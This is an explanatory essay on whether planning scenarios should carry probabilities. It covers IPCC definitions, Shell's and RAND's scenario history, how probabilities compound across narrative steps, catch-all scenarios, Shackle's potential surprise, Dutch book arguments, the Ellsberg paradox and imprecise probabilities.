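# Should scenarios carry probabilities, and how can a few unrepeatable cases be weighted?

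## What is a scenario, and what would its probability measure?

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could unfold. Planners usually write a few at a time, and the ones they publish or use together form a scenario set. Strategists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, pioneered the method for military planning. The oil company Shell brought it into business in the early 1970s, and by the late 1980s climate scientists were comparing the effects of several emission scenarios. AI forecasters now write scenarios too. People in all these fields disagree about whether a scenario should have a weight, which is the probability someone gives it within its set.

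Part of the disagreement is about words. "Scenario" covers several different things, and so does "probability".

### Scenarios, forecasts, projections and goals

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and technological change. This definition appears in *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, the glossary to the IPCC's 2022 volume on cutting emissions, which adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. A forecaster commits to a view of what will happen or what is most likely to happen. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a guide for users of its climate data, a projection becomes a forecast once someone labels it "most likely".

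In these definitions, "plausible" means that someone has judged a future possible enough to be worth considering, without stating a probability. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives implausible futures zero or negligible likelihood and allows plausible ones to be presented with or without a probability. Plausibility is therefore a minimum threshold, and a future that meets it could have a probability of 2% or 60%. But people do sometimes use the word as if it measured how likely a future is. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019), a review of scenario practice in climate, energy and law, quotes a manager at National Grid, the British network company, who said in 2014 that his team applied no probabilities to its energy scenarios and liked to think of each as "equally plausible". The review notes that one could take this as endorsing the view that no scenario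 is more likely than another, which is itself a claim about probabilities.

A conditional projection describes what would follow if certain assumptions held, with no claim that they will. It can contain probabilities of its own, which often causes confusion. The IPCC defines a "1.5°C pathway" as a course of emissions that gives roughly a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, or of bringing it back below that level by about 2100. That chance concerns how the climate would respond to those emissions, not how likely the world is to follow that course.

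Other scenarios describe routes to a goal. Wheatcroft and colleagues give the example of the Greater London Authority's climate plan, which contains four scenarios for making London carbon neutral by 2050. Asking how probable one of these is would be odd, at least for the authority itself, because the answer depends partly on which one it pursues.

Definitions also differ on whether a scenario is a path of events or the state in which the path ends. In one chapter of its 2007 assessment, the IPCC describes a scenario as a "possible future state of the world", while in another it repeats an older definition, about how the future might develop. The difference matters for probability because many paths can lead to one end state, so the end state is at least as probable as any single path to it. For example, in the lowest of the four standard pathways in the IPCC's glossary, the push that greenhouse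 gases give to the Earth's energy balance peaks at about 3 watts per square metre and then declines to 2.6 in 2100. Another path might reach the same level in 2100 by climbing slowly and never exceeding it.

### Frequency, belief and deep uncertainty

On one view, a probability is a frequency, meaning the share of a group of past cases (the reference class) that had the feature of interest. The probability that a newborn is a boy is then the share of boys among births. This works for things that repeat, but a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) calls this the problem of the single case, and its examples of unrepeatable events include a presidential election and a civil war. The world's emissions between now and 2100 are also unrepeatable.

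On another view, a probability is a degree of belief. This subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how confident a person is, and it is traditionally defined by a bet. Someone has a degree of belief of 0.3 in an event if 0.3 units is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The event does not have to be repeatable. Her numbers must be consistent with each other: none may be negative, the whole range of possibilities must get 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible events happens must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. These rules put almost no limit on the individual numbers, and a person can obey them all while holding opinions that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "we would normally call crazy". A weight of 30% on a scenario is nearly always a subjective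 probability, so it is fair to ask whose belief it measures and what evidence that belief is based on.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of the models that relate the driving forces in a system, the probability distributions for its key variables, and the way to weigh one outcome against another. Not knowing is different from not agreeing, because parties who cannot agree on a probability may each still have one. Suppose one energy economist puts a 10% probability on Britain heating most of its homes with hydrogen by 2050, and a colleague puts it at 70%. The ministry that employs them both is deeply uncertain because its advisers do not share a probability. If it averages their figures, it gets 40%, which neither of them believes.

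### Why a detailed story is improbable as written

Take a scenario with ten steps, each of them 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened (an illustration again). The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Carried through all ten steps, this gives

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. Every step looked like a good bet, and the story as a whole will still turn out wrong about nine times in ten. For the whole to have even odds, each step would need a probability of about 93%. Twenty steps at 80% leave about 1%. Long narratives such as AI 2027, a dated story of AI development that a group of forecasters published in 2025, have a good many more steps than ten.

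The condition "given that all the earlier ones have happened" can greatly change the result. Wheatcroft and colleagues describe a town considering a district heating scheme shortly before an election. If a green-minded party wins, it will probably both raise carbon taxes and increase subsidies for renewable energy. Suppose each measure has a 40% chance on its own. Multiplying the two figures gives 16% for the pair, but both measures depend on the same election, so the true figure may be close to 40%. Coherence therefore makes a story more probable than a random collection of events that are individually just as likely. But the whole story can never be more probable than its least likely step, and adding detail can never raise its probability.

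The extreme case is a scenario that specifies an exact curve. Energy planners, for example, often specify an electricity price for every year. The real price will almost certainly not follow that curve, so Wheatcroft and colleagues call putting a probability on it "a difficult and, arguably, meaningless task". "Meaningless" seems too strong, because the probability has a clear meaning and is practically zero. It is useless, however, because every rival curve also has a probability of practically zero, and nobody deciding on a heating network cares whether prices follow one exact curve.

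### Regions, overlaps and the catch-all

The planner cares whether prices will go roughly that way, so a weight makes sense only if the scenario stands for a range of futures that are similar enough for the decision at hand. The name of climate scientists' standard pathways, "Representative Concentration Pathways", reflects this idea. The IPCC explains that "representative" means each pathway is only one of many possible scenarios that would lead to the same change in the Earth's energy balance.

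Regions need boundaries, and published scenarios rarely define them. Wheatcroft and colleagues discuss defining scenarios by level, such as a "high", "medium" or "low" electricity price, but they note that someone must then translate these labels into model inputs. Someone must also decide where "high" begins. Lowering that threshold increases the weight on "high" even if nobody's beliefs about electricity prices have changed.

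Equal weights don't avoid the difficulty either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to one foot. For the same cubes, the probability that an edge is shorter than half a foot is 1/2 if probability is spread evenly over edge lengths, 1/4 if it is spread over face areas, and 1/8 if it is spread over volumes. Similarly, a weight of one third for each of three price scenarios depends on how somebody divided up the possibilities.

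The representative story is also only one point in its region. If a planner gives the region a weight of 40% but tests a flood barrier against the story alone, the barrier might still fail under other futures in that region.

For the weights in a set to sum to one, the regions must not overlap. Overlap is easy to introduce by mistake, because writers define scenarios in different ways: by how favourable the future is, whether some event occurs, or how high some quantity goes. For example, "a green government wins" and "carbon taxes rise steeply" overlap heavily. Someone could reasonably give each a probability of 60%, for a total of 120%, because both can happen together.

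The regions must also cover every possible future. A few stories can't do that, so some probability has to be kept for a catch-all, which covers the futures that no named scenario describes. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest giving a "something else" scenario a prior probability, the weight held before new evidence comes in. Without a catch-all, the weights hold only if one of the named scenarios comes true. In an invented example, a forecaster gives three scenarios 50%, 30% and 20% on that assumption, then decides that there is a 20% chance of something else. The three weights fall to 40%, 24% and 16%, and the catch-all gets 20%.

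The probability given to the catch-all is hard to defend. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) classes omissions due to lack of knowledge as "completeness uncertainties", which are in principle impossible to quantify or reduce. It also warns that rare events might produce outcomes fundamentally different from those of its model runs. A person can still state a degree of belief that the list is incomplete, but she cannot calculate it from the model that produced the list. She also cannot test a plan against the catch-all, because it doesn't describe a particular future. Including it does keep the named scenarios from being assigned probability that nobody has reason to give them.

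### The most likely case and the median

A writer who wants one central story has to choose what "central" means. Suppose a forecaster holds the following views about when some event will happen (the figures are illustrative).

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
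| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later | 43% | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2027. The median, the year by which the event is at least 50% likely to have happened, is 2030. If the forecaster sets her story in 2027, she has picked the most probable year but is 80% confident that the event will come later. Readers who take 2027 as the date she expects will be three years too early. If she sets the story in 2030, it matches her median, but she considers that year half as likely as 2027.

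The most likely case also depends on how one groups the years. Together, 2028 and 2029 have a probability of 27%, more than 2027 has. Regrouping the earlier years like this does not change the median. The median also stays the same if "later" includes "never", although there is then no average date.

### Three questions that people confuse

People arguing about whether scenarios should carry probabilities often mix up three questions. The first is whether the probability exists, which requires that the scenario stand for a bounded set of possible futures and that somebody hold a belief about it. The second is whether anyone can know the probability well enough to rely on it, and the third is whether publishing it helps readers. Wheatcroft and colleagues touch on all three within a few paragraphs. They say that probabilities are ill-defined when a set of scenarios leaves out some possible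 futures, that assessing them is extremely difficult even when it does not, and that in many cases their value is questionable. These objections need separate answers. Defining the scenarios more sharply would answer the first, but it would not help a forecaster with no record of estimating such probabilities well. Even with a superb record, the forecaster would not know whether a minister who reads "10%" will treat it as "never".

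## Why did scenario planners refuse probabilities, and do their reasons hold?

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, began writing scenarios in the 1950s. They described different sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and he used them to convince the US Air Force that such a crisis could unfold in many ways. Kahn insisted that the sequences were hypothetical, so he had no use for probabilities. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) gives this account in a review of the question. Millett, an American consultant, had run more than 100 scenario projects, most of them with probabilities.

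Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in the 1960s, and two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Shell, came to ask him whether scenarios could work for business. Wilson finished his first project before Wack did. His team wrote four futures for the American consumer market up to 1980 and estimated their probabilities by intuition. Wack did not assign probabilities to his scenarios. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell had brought in Wack, a former magazine editor, to win the attention of its most senior executives, and he did it by telling plausible stories about how the company's surroundings might change.

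Wilson later moved to SRI International, an American research institute whose consultants worked closely with Shell's planners. There he gave up probabilities and adopted Wack's approach, though Millett does not suggest that the General Electric numbers had turned out badly. Peter Schwartz, who learned the method at SRI and Shell, helped found the consultancy Global Business Network in 1988 and wrote the book from which most later practitioners learned. He and his colleagues kept the rule against probabilities.

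### What Shell did in practice

Shell's planners tried probabilities before turning to scenarios. In January 1971 they wrote "A Probabilistic Approach", a paper forecasting how much the governments of oil-exporting countries would take from each barrel. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, recalls that the planners apparently could not conceive of oil costing more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, had privately guessed $10 to $12, and he says the 1973 price rise was in line with his expectations.

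Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes six scenarios his team showed to Shell's top management in September 1972. Three included a disruption of oil supplies around 1975, and Wack called this group "the most likely outcome". The other three assumed that the world would somehow find enough oil, and the team wrote them to show managers how much would have to go right for business to carry on as usual. Wack nicknamed one of the other three the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was that exploration would have to succeed in every producing region at once, when Shell's own staff put the chance of finding enough oil in each region at 30%. As an illustration, if there were three regions and their results were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%.

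By 1973 Wack's team had dropped the optimistic group of scenarios and regarded the disruption as certain, with only its date, its size and people's reactions still unknown. So the planners ranked futures by likelihood, using at least one numerical estimate, and told managers the result. Derbyshire (2016) writes in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that Shell relied exclusively on plausibility. That seems right only in that the finished scenarios carried no numerical probabilities.

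### Attention to the most likely future

Derbyshire reports that Jefferson himself thought probabilities undermined the exercise, because people concentrated on the numbers and lost the motivation to examine futures that seemed improbable but could do great damage. According to Millett, the planners at Shell, SRI and Global Business Network worried that managers, who were used to forecasts, would treat the most probable scenario as another forecast and plan only for it.

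These planners had watched managers use scenarios, so their worry deserves some weight. But managers also pick favourites when scenarios have no probabilities. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, an article about Wack, warns that three scenarios along a single dimension will tempt managers to treat the middle one as the most likely. In Millett's experience, executives favour the scenarios they find "most interesting", which tend to reflect the company's culture and wishful thinking. He argues that probabilities force executives to consider a likely future they would rather ignore.

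Jefferson worries that managers will neglect an unlikely disaster, and Millett that they will neglect a likely disappointment. Both draw on their own careers, and neither compared teams that used probabilities with similar teams that didn't, so it is hard to say which mistake is more common or does more harm.

A low probability alone is no reason to ignore a scenario. Suppose a company sees a 5% chance of losing £4 billion and a 60% chance of losing £100 million (invented figures). Multiplying each loss by its probability gives £200 million for the unlikely disaster and £60 million for the likely setback, so on that basis the disaster is the one to study first. This helps only if managers do the multiplication, and Jefferson complains that people stopped looking at a scenario once they saw its low probability.

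### False precision

A figure such as 35% can look like a measurement. Planners can reduce this problem by rounding or by giving a range such as "between a quarter and a half". Replacing the number with a word tends to make things worse.

The best evidence on this point comes from studies of how people read climate reports. The IPCC gives certain phrases fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of more than 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, asked members of the public in 24 countries, in 17 languages, what probabilities they thought such statements conveyed. People gave figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each phrase, the answers moved closer to the intended meaning, and people distinguished better between phrases. An earlier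 American experiment by Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had also found large differences between individuals, which correlated with their political ideology and their views on climate change. A planner who writes "unlikely" to avoid false precision therefore still conveys a probability, but it varies between readers and the planner doesn't know what it is.

These experiments tested phrases in scientific findings, not in scenarios, but it seems unlikely that people would interpret "plausible" more consistently than "likely".

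A better version of the precision objection concerns the evidence behind a number. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde illustrate it in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* with an example from two philosophers. Miss Julie is considering bets on three tennis matches. In the first, she knows both players well, has watched them often and expects a very close game. In the second, she has never heard of either player. In the third, she knows that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She might give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, yet many people would bet only on the first.

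The number 50% doesn't show this difference. Derbyshire and colleagues propose recording it with what the economist John Maynard Keynes called evidential weight, which they interpret as how complete the relevant evidence is. They don't try to calculate it. A planning team would compare the main uncertainties, judge where the gaps in its knowledge are largest, and build its scenarios around those.

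That is a sensible way to choose what to write scenarios about, but it doesn't show how likely any of the scenarios is. A planner can report both a probability and how much is known, as in "about 50%, and we know almost nothing about the players". Readers then know that the estimate could change a lot. If Miss Julie learned which player in the third match was the professional, her 50% would jump to nearly 100% or nearly 0%.

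### Breaks in the trend

Wack objected mainly to forecasting. He accepted that forecasts are often reasonably accurate, because tomorrow's world usually resembles today's, but he thought this made them dangerous. They fail when conditions change sharply, which is when managers need them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Millett quotes a former colleague who remembered Wack calling any form of mechanical extrapolation, modelling or probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

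But assigning a probability doesn't require extrapolating a past trend. Someone can give a probability to a break in the trend as easily as to its continuation, as in "There is a 40% chance that the exporting countries will cut production before 1976." Millett similarly says that the probabilities used with scenarios draw on judgement and imagination as well as past data.

Shell's record suggests that the real difficulty was imagining a large enough change. Both the probabilistic paper of 1971 and the scenarios that followed missed the price rise. Jefferson reports that in the scenario book of January 1973, Shell's planners expected sudden changes in the price and availability of oil before 1980. Even so, oil reached only $6.15 a barrel in their highest-price scenario, "Energy Crisis".

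Some ways of helping people imagine larger changes work just as well alongside probabilities. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, suggest asking planners to assume that an extreme result has already happened and then explain what caused it. They cite a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in which this shift from future to past led people to think of more causes. A team could do this exercise first and then estimate probabilities.

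### Agreement within the team

Another reason on Millett's list is that asking for probabilities starts arguments among the people who write the scenarios. Working on scenarios together is supposed to unite a team behind the plans that follow, but experience suggests that teams rarely agree on how probable the stories are, even when they agree on which are plausible.

But a manager who gives a story a 5% chance and a colleague who gives it 60% can both call it plausible. Shell's planners disagreed in this way over two long-term scenarios they published in 1974. "A New Belle Epoque", named after the peaceful and prosperous years in Europe before the First World War, was optimistic, and "World of Internal Contradictions" was darker. Jefferson remembers that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland took the optimistic scenario seriously, while most of the group thought the darker one more realistic.

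So leaving out the numbers made the size of the disagreement about likelihood harder to see, without resolving it. If Wack had said 50% and Jefferson 10%, the group could have asked what Wack knew about economic recovery that Jefferson did not. If they had said 35% and 30%, they would have had little to argue about. Postponing the numbers may be wise for a company that mainly wants to get a divided team talking, but a company about to spend heavily on refineries would probably want to know that its advisers disagree.

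### A complete list of outcomes

The most philosophical objection is that probabilities require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. Derbyshire and colleagues, drawing on Jefferson's work, give this as one reason Shell avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s. Its planners were looking decades ahead and could not list possibilities that nobody had yet imagined. Derbyshire and colleagues also argue that the future itself is open, because people are free to change their behaviour and invent things. If so, even a perfectly informed observer could not write the complete list today.

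The British economist G. L. S. Shackle had developed this argument since the 1930s. He recognised a kindred approach at Shell. In a letter of April 1981, quoted in Jefferson's *The Passage of Time* (2014), he said that a lecture explaining Shell's thinking had made him "extremely excited". When someone thinks of a new possibility, giving it some probability means taking probability from the others. Shackle objected that discovering a fourth possible outcome does not make the first three less possible.

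His alternative, potential surprise, measures disbelief. A person rates how surprised she would be by each outcome, given how she sees the world now. Zero means the outcome seems perfectly possible, and the top of the scale means it seems impossible. The ratings don't have to sum to a fixed total. The following figures are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10.

| Oil price | Probability at first | Probability after the embargo is thought of | Surprise at first | Surprise after the embargo is thought of |
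|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 54% | 0 | 0 |
| Slow rise | 30% | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| Fall | 10% | 9% | 4 | 4 |
| Sudden jump after an embargo | Not listed | 10% | Not listed | 3 |

To choose between strategies, the person imagines what she could gain or lose from each, then picks out the gain and the loss that hold her attention most because they are large and would not surprise her too much. Shackle called these the focus outcomes. For example, again with invented figures, expanding a refinery might have a focus gain of £500 million and a focus loss of £2 billion, while waiting might have a gain of £100 million and a loss of £300 million. She compares the two pairs and chooses according to her appetite for uncertainty. Derbyshire points out that scenario planners do something similar when they build stories around extreme but plausible outcomes.

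The usual reply to Shackle is to include a catch-all from the start. He objected that a catch-all merely admits that the list is incomplete, and that the probabilities will still need adjusting when something new emerges from it. But the admission seems useful to me, and the adjustment need not be a problem. If the planner in the table had kept 15% for "something else", she could have taken the embargo's 10% from there, leaving 5%, without changing the other probabilities. They would have to fall only if the new outcome seemed more probable than the whole catch-all.

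When a new possibility is added, the probabilities of the others should fall. A detective with three suspects who learns that a fourth person had a key to the house should be less confident that any one of the three is guilty. Shackle's measure, potential surprise, doesn't change for the three, because it records whether each *could* have done it. A planner can use potential surprise to decide which futures to take seriously, but not to divide money between two futures that both rate zero, even if she thinks one is five times as likely as the other. The measure also doesn't cover outcomes that nobody has imagined, since nobody can rate them for surprise either.

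A set of scenarios can be incomplete whether or not it carries probabilities. Managers who receive four scenarios without numbers may still assume that the future lies among them. Wright and Goodwin describe a set in which economic growth ranges from –1% to 4%, and ask how anyone can be sure that this is the full range. If planners assign 15% to outcomes outside their scenarios, readers at least know that the planners aren't sure the set is complete.

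### Treating all scenarios as equally likely

Some opponents of probabilities tell managers to consider all the scenarios equally likely, so that they will prepare for each one. But this also assigns probabilities, which are 25% each if there are four scenarios and no catch-all.

Wack's first scenario experiment at Shell, in France, combined two questions: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether the government would open up the oil market. Giving each of the four combinations a 25% probability implies a 50% chance of plentiful gas and a 50% chance of a more open market. It also implies that knowing the answer to one question wouldn't help predict the other. A planner might believe all this, but she should have a reason for assigning those probabilities.

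In all four scenarios that Wack's team wrote in 1971, governments raised their tax on oil when their agreement with the companies came up for renegotiation in 1975. Weighting these scenarios equally would give that increase a probability of 100%. Equal weights on the six scenarios of 1972 would give the disruption that Wack considered most likely a probability of 50%, because it occurred in three of them. If his team had split one of those three into two versions, the probability would have risen to four sevenths, or 57%, although nothing about the oil market had changed.

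The problem is worse when planners deliberately choose extremes, as they do in the most common method today. They take two important uncertainties, pick a plausible extreme at each end of both, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. In an example from Derbyshire and colleagues, the Bank of England's interest rate in five years is either –2% or 15%. If each scenario stands for the futures nearest to it, equal weights imply a 50% chance that the rate will be above the midpoint, 6.5%.

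"Give every scenario equal attention" is better advice because it concerns how managers spend their time, and they can follow it whatever they believe about likelihood. A team might spend a day on each of four scenarios and still think one is three times as likely as another.

### What a story does to judgement

Scenarios can change how likely readers think events are, even when planners publish no probabilities. Wright and Goodwin describe a bias that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the simulation heuristic, in which imagining a sequence of events makes it seem more likely than the probabilities of the separate events justify. The effect is stronger when each event causes the next, which is how good scenario writers try to connect events.

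In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 professional forecasters, many of whom had used scenarios in their work, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Adding the invasion can never raise the probability, but the average estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone. These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. In a similar question about oil, the average was 0.36% for a large price rise and a 30% fall in American consumption, and 0.22% for the fall alone.

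No individual forecaster contradicted herself, since each saw only one version. The invasion probably gave people a reason for the suspension that had not occurred to those who saw only the outcome. A scenario can therefore correct an estimate that was too low because readers had overlooked a way the outcome could happen. But forecasters still gave the detailed version a higher probability, and a reader of a long, vivid scenario has no obvious way to tell how much of her confidence comes from the detail.

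Scenarios do not reliably improve forecasts either. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) found that optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can worsen people's forecasts of product demand and the production decisions based on them. This is evidence against assuming that a scenario without numbers is harmless. It does not show that scenarios fail in their usual use, because predicting sales is very different from planning energy policy over thirty years.

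Wright and Goodwin suggest offering several scenarios with different chains of causes, so that no single story dominates. That may reduce overconfidence in one future, but each story could still seem more probable than it should. Assigning probabilities that must sum to 100% would expose the problem, because a reader who thought each of four rival scenarios was 40% likely would get a total of 160%.

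### Millett's case for numbers

Millett answers the question in his title with "Yes, when...". He mainly argues that scenario writers already make judgements about likelihood, and that they have to explain those judgements when they use numbers. If someone says that a new fuel has a 70% chance of succeeding, her colleagues can ask why it isn't 30%. Her answer may reveal an assumption about costs or regulation that would otherwise have stayed hidden in the story.

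He also thinks probabilities help a company separate the future it expects from the one it wants. If the scenario it wants has a probability of only 15%, managers can ask what would make it more likely and whether they could bring that about. They can revise the number as events unfold. At Battelle, the American research organisation where he worked, Millett used software for cross-impact analysis, which adjusts the probability of each development according to experts' views of how the others would affect it.

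He had managed the reprogramming of that software and ran his own consultancy, so he was not a neutral judge. His evidence is his experience with clients. He reports no test of whether clients who received probabilities made better decisions, and the opponents' evidence has the same weakness.

Millett recommends probabilities when four conditions hold: there is enough time and money for the analysis; the scenario team is comfortable with probabilities that express judgement; the company's culture values quantitative methods and distrusts purely qualitative reasoning; and its managers understand the strengths and limits of such numbers. Otherwise, he accepts that a company may do better with Shell-style scenarios. These conditions would help a consultant predict whether a client will welcome probabilities. But a company could meet all four with estimates no better than guesses, because none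 of the conditions concerns how well the people supplying the numbers can estimate them.

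## Can an event that happens only once have a probability, and can the number be checked?

Millett's four conditions don't cover whether the people supplying the probabilities are good at estimating them. A weather forecaster can find out by comparing her forecasts with the next day's weather. Wright and Goodwin suggest that this quick feedback helps explain why weather forecasts are so well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities closely match how often the events happen. Nobody can rerun a century to see how often a scenario comes true, and several influential writers concluded that such scenarios have no probability to estimate.

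### Frequencies and unmeasurable uncertainty

In 1919 the mathematician Richard von Mises gave the frequency view its first precise form. He defined a probability as the value that the share of successes approaches in an endless sequence of trials. A single event is not a sequence, so in his theory it has no probability. Even a coin's probability can't be settled by tossing it, because a finite run of tosses can neither confirm nor refute a claim about an endless one, as EBSCO's *Mises Develops the Frequency Theory of Probability* points out.

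Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention a common reply that every event is unique in some way and everything depends on the reference class. An insurer treats a fire in one house as one of many house fires. A forecaster could likewise treat a future oil embargo as one of many embargoes, trade disputes or shocks to the oil market. Each grouping gives a different frequency, and the frequency theory has no rule for choosing among them.

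Other theorists treat probability as a property of the physical set-up, which they call a propensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying in a year. On this view even a single atom has this probability of decaying, but physicists know the figure from observing a great many atoms. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the propensities of the world economy.

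The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated risk, which people can measure by counting equally likely cases or past instances, from uncertainty, which they can't. His example of uncertainty was a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory, a situation too unlike any other to belong to a useful class. Keynes made a similar point in 1937 about the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. He wrote that "we simply do not know" such things and that there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability for them.

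People can have degrees of belief about an event that happens only once, even though Knight and Keynes were right that nobody can calculate its probability from data. Knight observed that a businessman will often estimate how likely his own estimate is to be correct. A manufacturer who borrows heavily to build a second factory is acting as if he thinks good sales are fairly likely.

### The Dutch book argument

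The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring belief through bets in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea independently. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if she assigned a single probability to each event and a single value to each outcome, and always picked the option with the highest expected value. One of his axioms is the sure-thing principle: if two options give the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should make no difference to the choice between them.

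The usual reason given for why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side.

The argument uses the betting definition of belief, so a forecaster who is 30% confident that the oil price will rise will pay or accept 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if it does. Suppose she also prices a ticket on a fall at 20p, and a ticket that pays if the price moves either way at 40p (all the figures are invented). A bookmaker sells her the first two tickets for 50p and buys the third from her for 40p. She loses 10p whatever happens to the oil price.

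| Oil price | Her two tickets pay her | She owes on the ticket she sold | Her final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | £1 | £1 | –10p |
| Falls | £1 | £1 | –10p |
| Stays the same | Nothing | Nothing | –10p |

If she had priced the third ticket at 60p, the bookmaker would have reversed every trade and taken 10p again. Only 50p, the sum of the other two prices, is safe. The same trick works on a forecaster whose weights on a complete, non-overlapping scenario set add up to 120%. She pays £1.20 for a full set of tickets, exactly one of which pays £1. If her weights add up to 90%, the bookmaker buys the full set from her for 90p and collects £1.

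If a person's prices obey the rules, no set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. Two mathematicians, Kemeny and Lehman, proved this independently in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Without this result, the threat of a guaranteed loss would be a poor reason to obey the rules, because obeying them might leave her just as exposed. The proofs cover only certain kinds of betting, such as a finite number of bets.

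There are good objections to this argument. The forecaster can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that the same inconsistent prices also allow a sure gain, since a generous bookmaker could take the losing side of every trade above and leave her 10p richer. He calls this a "Czech Book".

These objections show that inconsistent beliefs need not cost money. They do not refute Ramsey and de Finetti's version of the argument, which says that the fault in such beliefs is a kind of inconsistency. A ticket on a rise and a ticket on a fall together pay the same as the third ticket, so the forecaster has priced the same payout at both 50p and 40p.

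Even this version assumes that a person would buy and sell a ticket at the same price. An oil analyst might pay up to 10p for a ticket that wins if there is an embargo within twenty years, refuse to sell one for less than 40p, and neither buy nor sell at prices in between. Those two prices don't expose her to a sure loss.

### Must a rational person have one number?

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, devised a test of Savage's axioms in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person bets on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, choosing first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

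| Bet | Wins £100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Black | Somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | Somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II, and also IV to III. If they are choosing by probability, the first preference means that

P(red) > P(black),

and the second means that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

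Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first line, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. Bets I and II both lose on yellow, and bets III and IV both win on it, so yellow should not affect either choice.

Ellsberg reported that some thoughtful people kept these preferences after he had shown them the conflict. They preferred bets I and IV because those have known chances.

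*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) argues that a rational choice needs reasons as well as consistency. Savage's axioms require a person to act as if she had a probability, but they don't help her find one. If nothing in her evidence favours 20% over 30%, it is hard to see why picking one would make her more rational.

She could instead keep a set of probabilities. In Ellsberg's urn, the set contains every probability of black from 0 to 2/3. Peter Walley, in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), interprets the ends of such a range as prices like the oil analyst's. The lower end is the most she would pay for a ticket, and the upper end is the least she would sell it for. The philosopher James Joyce compares the set to a committee whose members each hold exact probabilities. The person definitely believes only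 what all the members agree on, for example that an embargo is less likely than not.

Critics reply that a range of probabilities may leave a committee unable to decide. Suppose its members' estimates of the chance of an embargo run from 10% to 40%, and the company can pay £20 million for a reserve that would save it £100 million in an embargo. The expected saving is £10 million at the lowest estimate and £40 million at the highest, so the range doesn't settle whether to buy the reserve.

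Adam Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), shows how using a range of probabilities can go wrong over two decisions. One bet loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and a second bet reverses those payoffs, so taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But someone whose probability for the claim ranges from 10% to 90% may see no decisive reason to take either bet alone, turn down one and then the other, and miss the $5. Defenders of ranges can answer that she should judge the bets together, since she knows both are coming.

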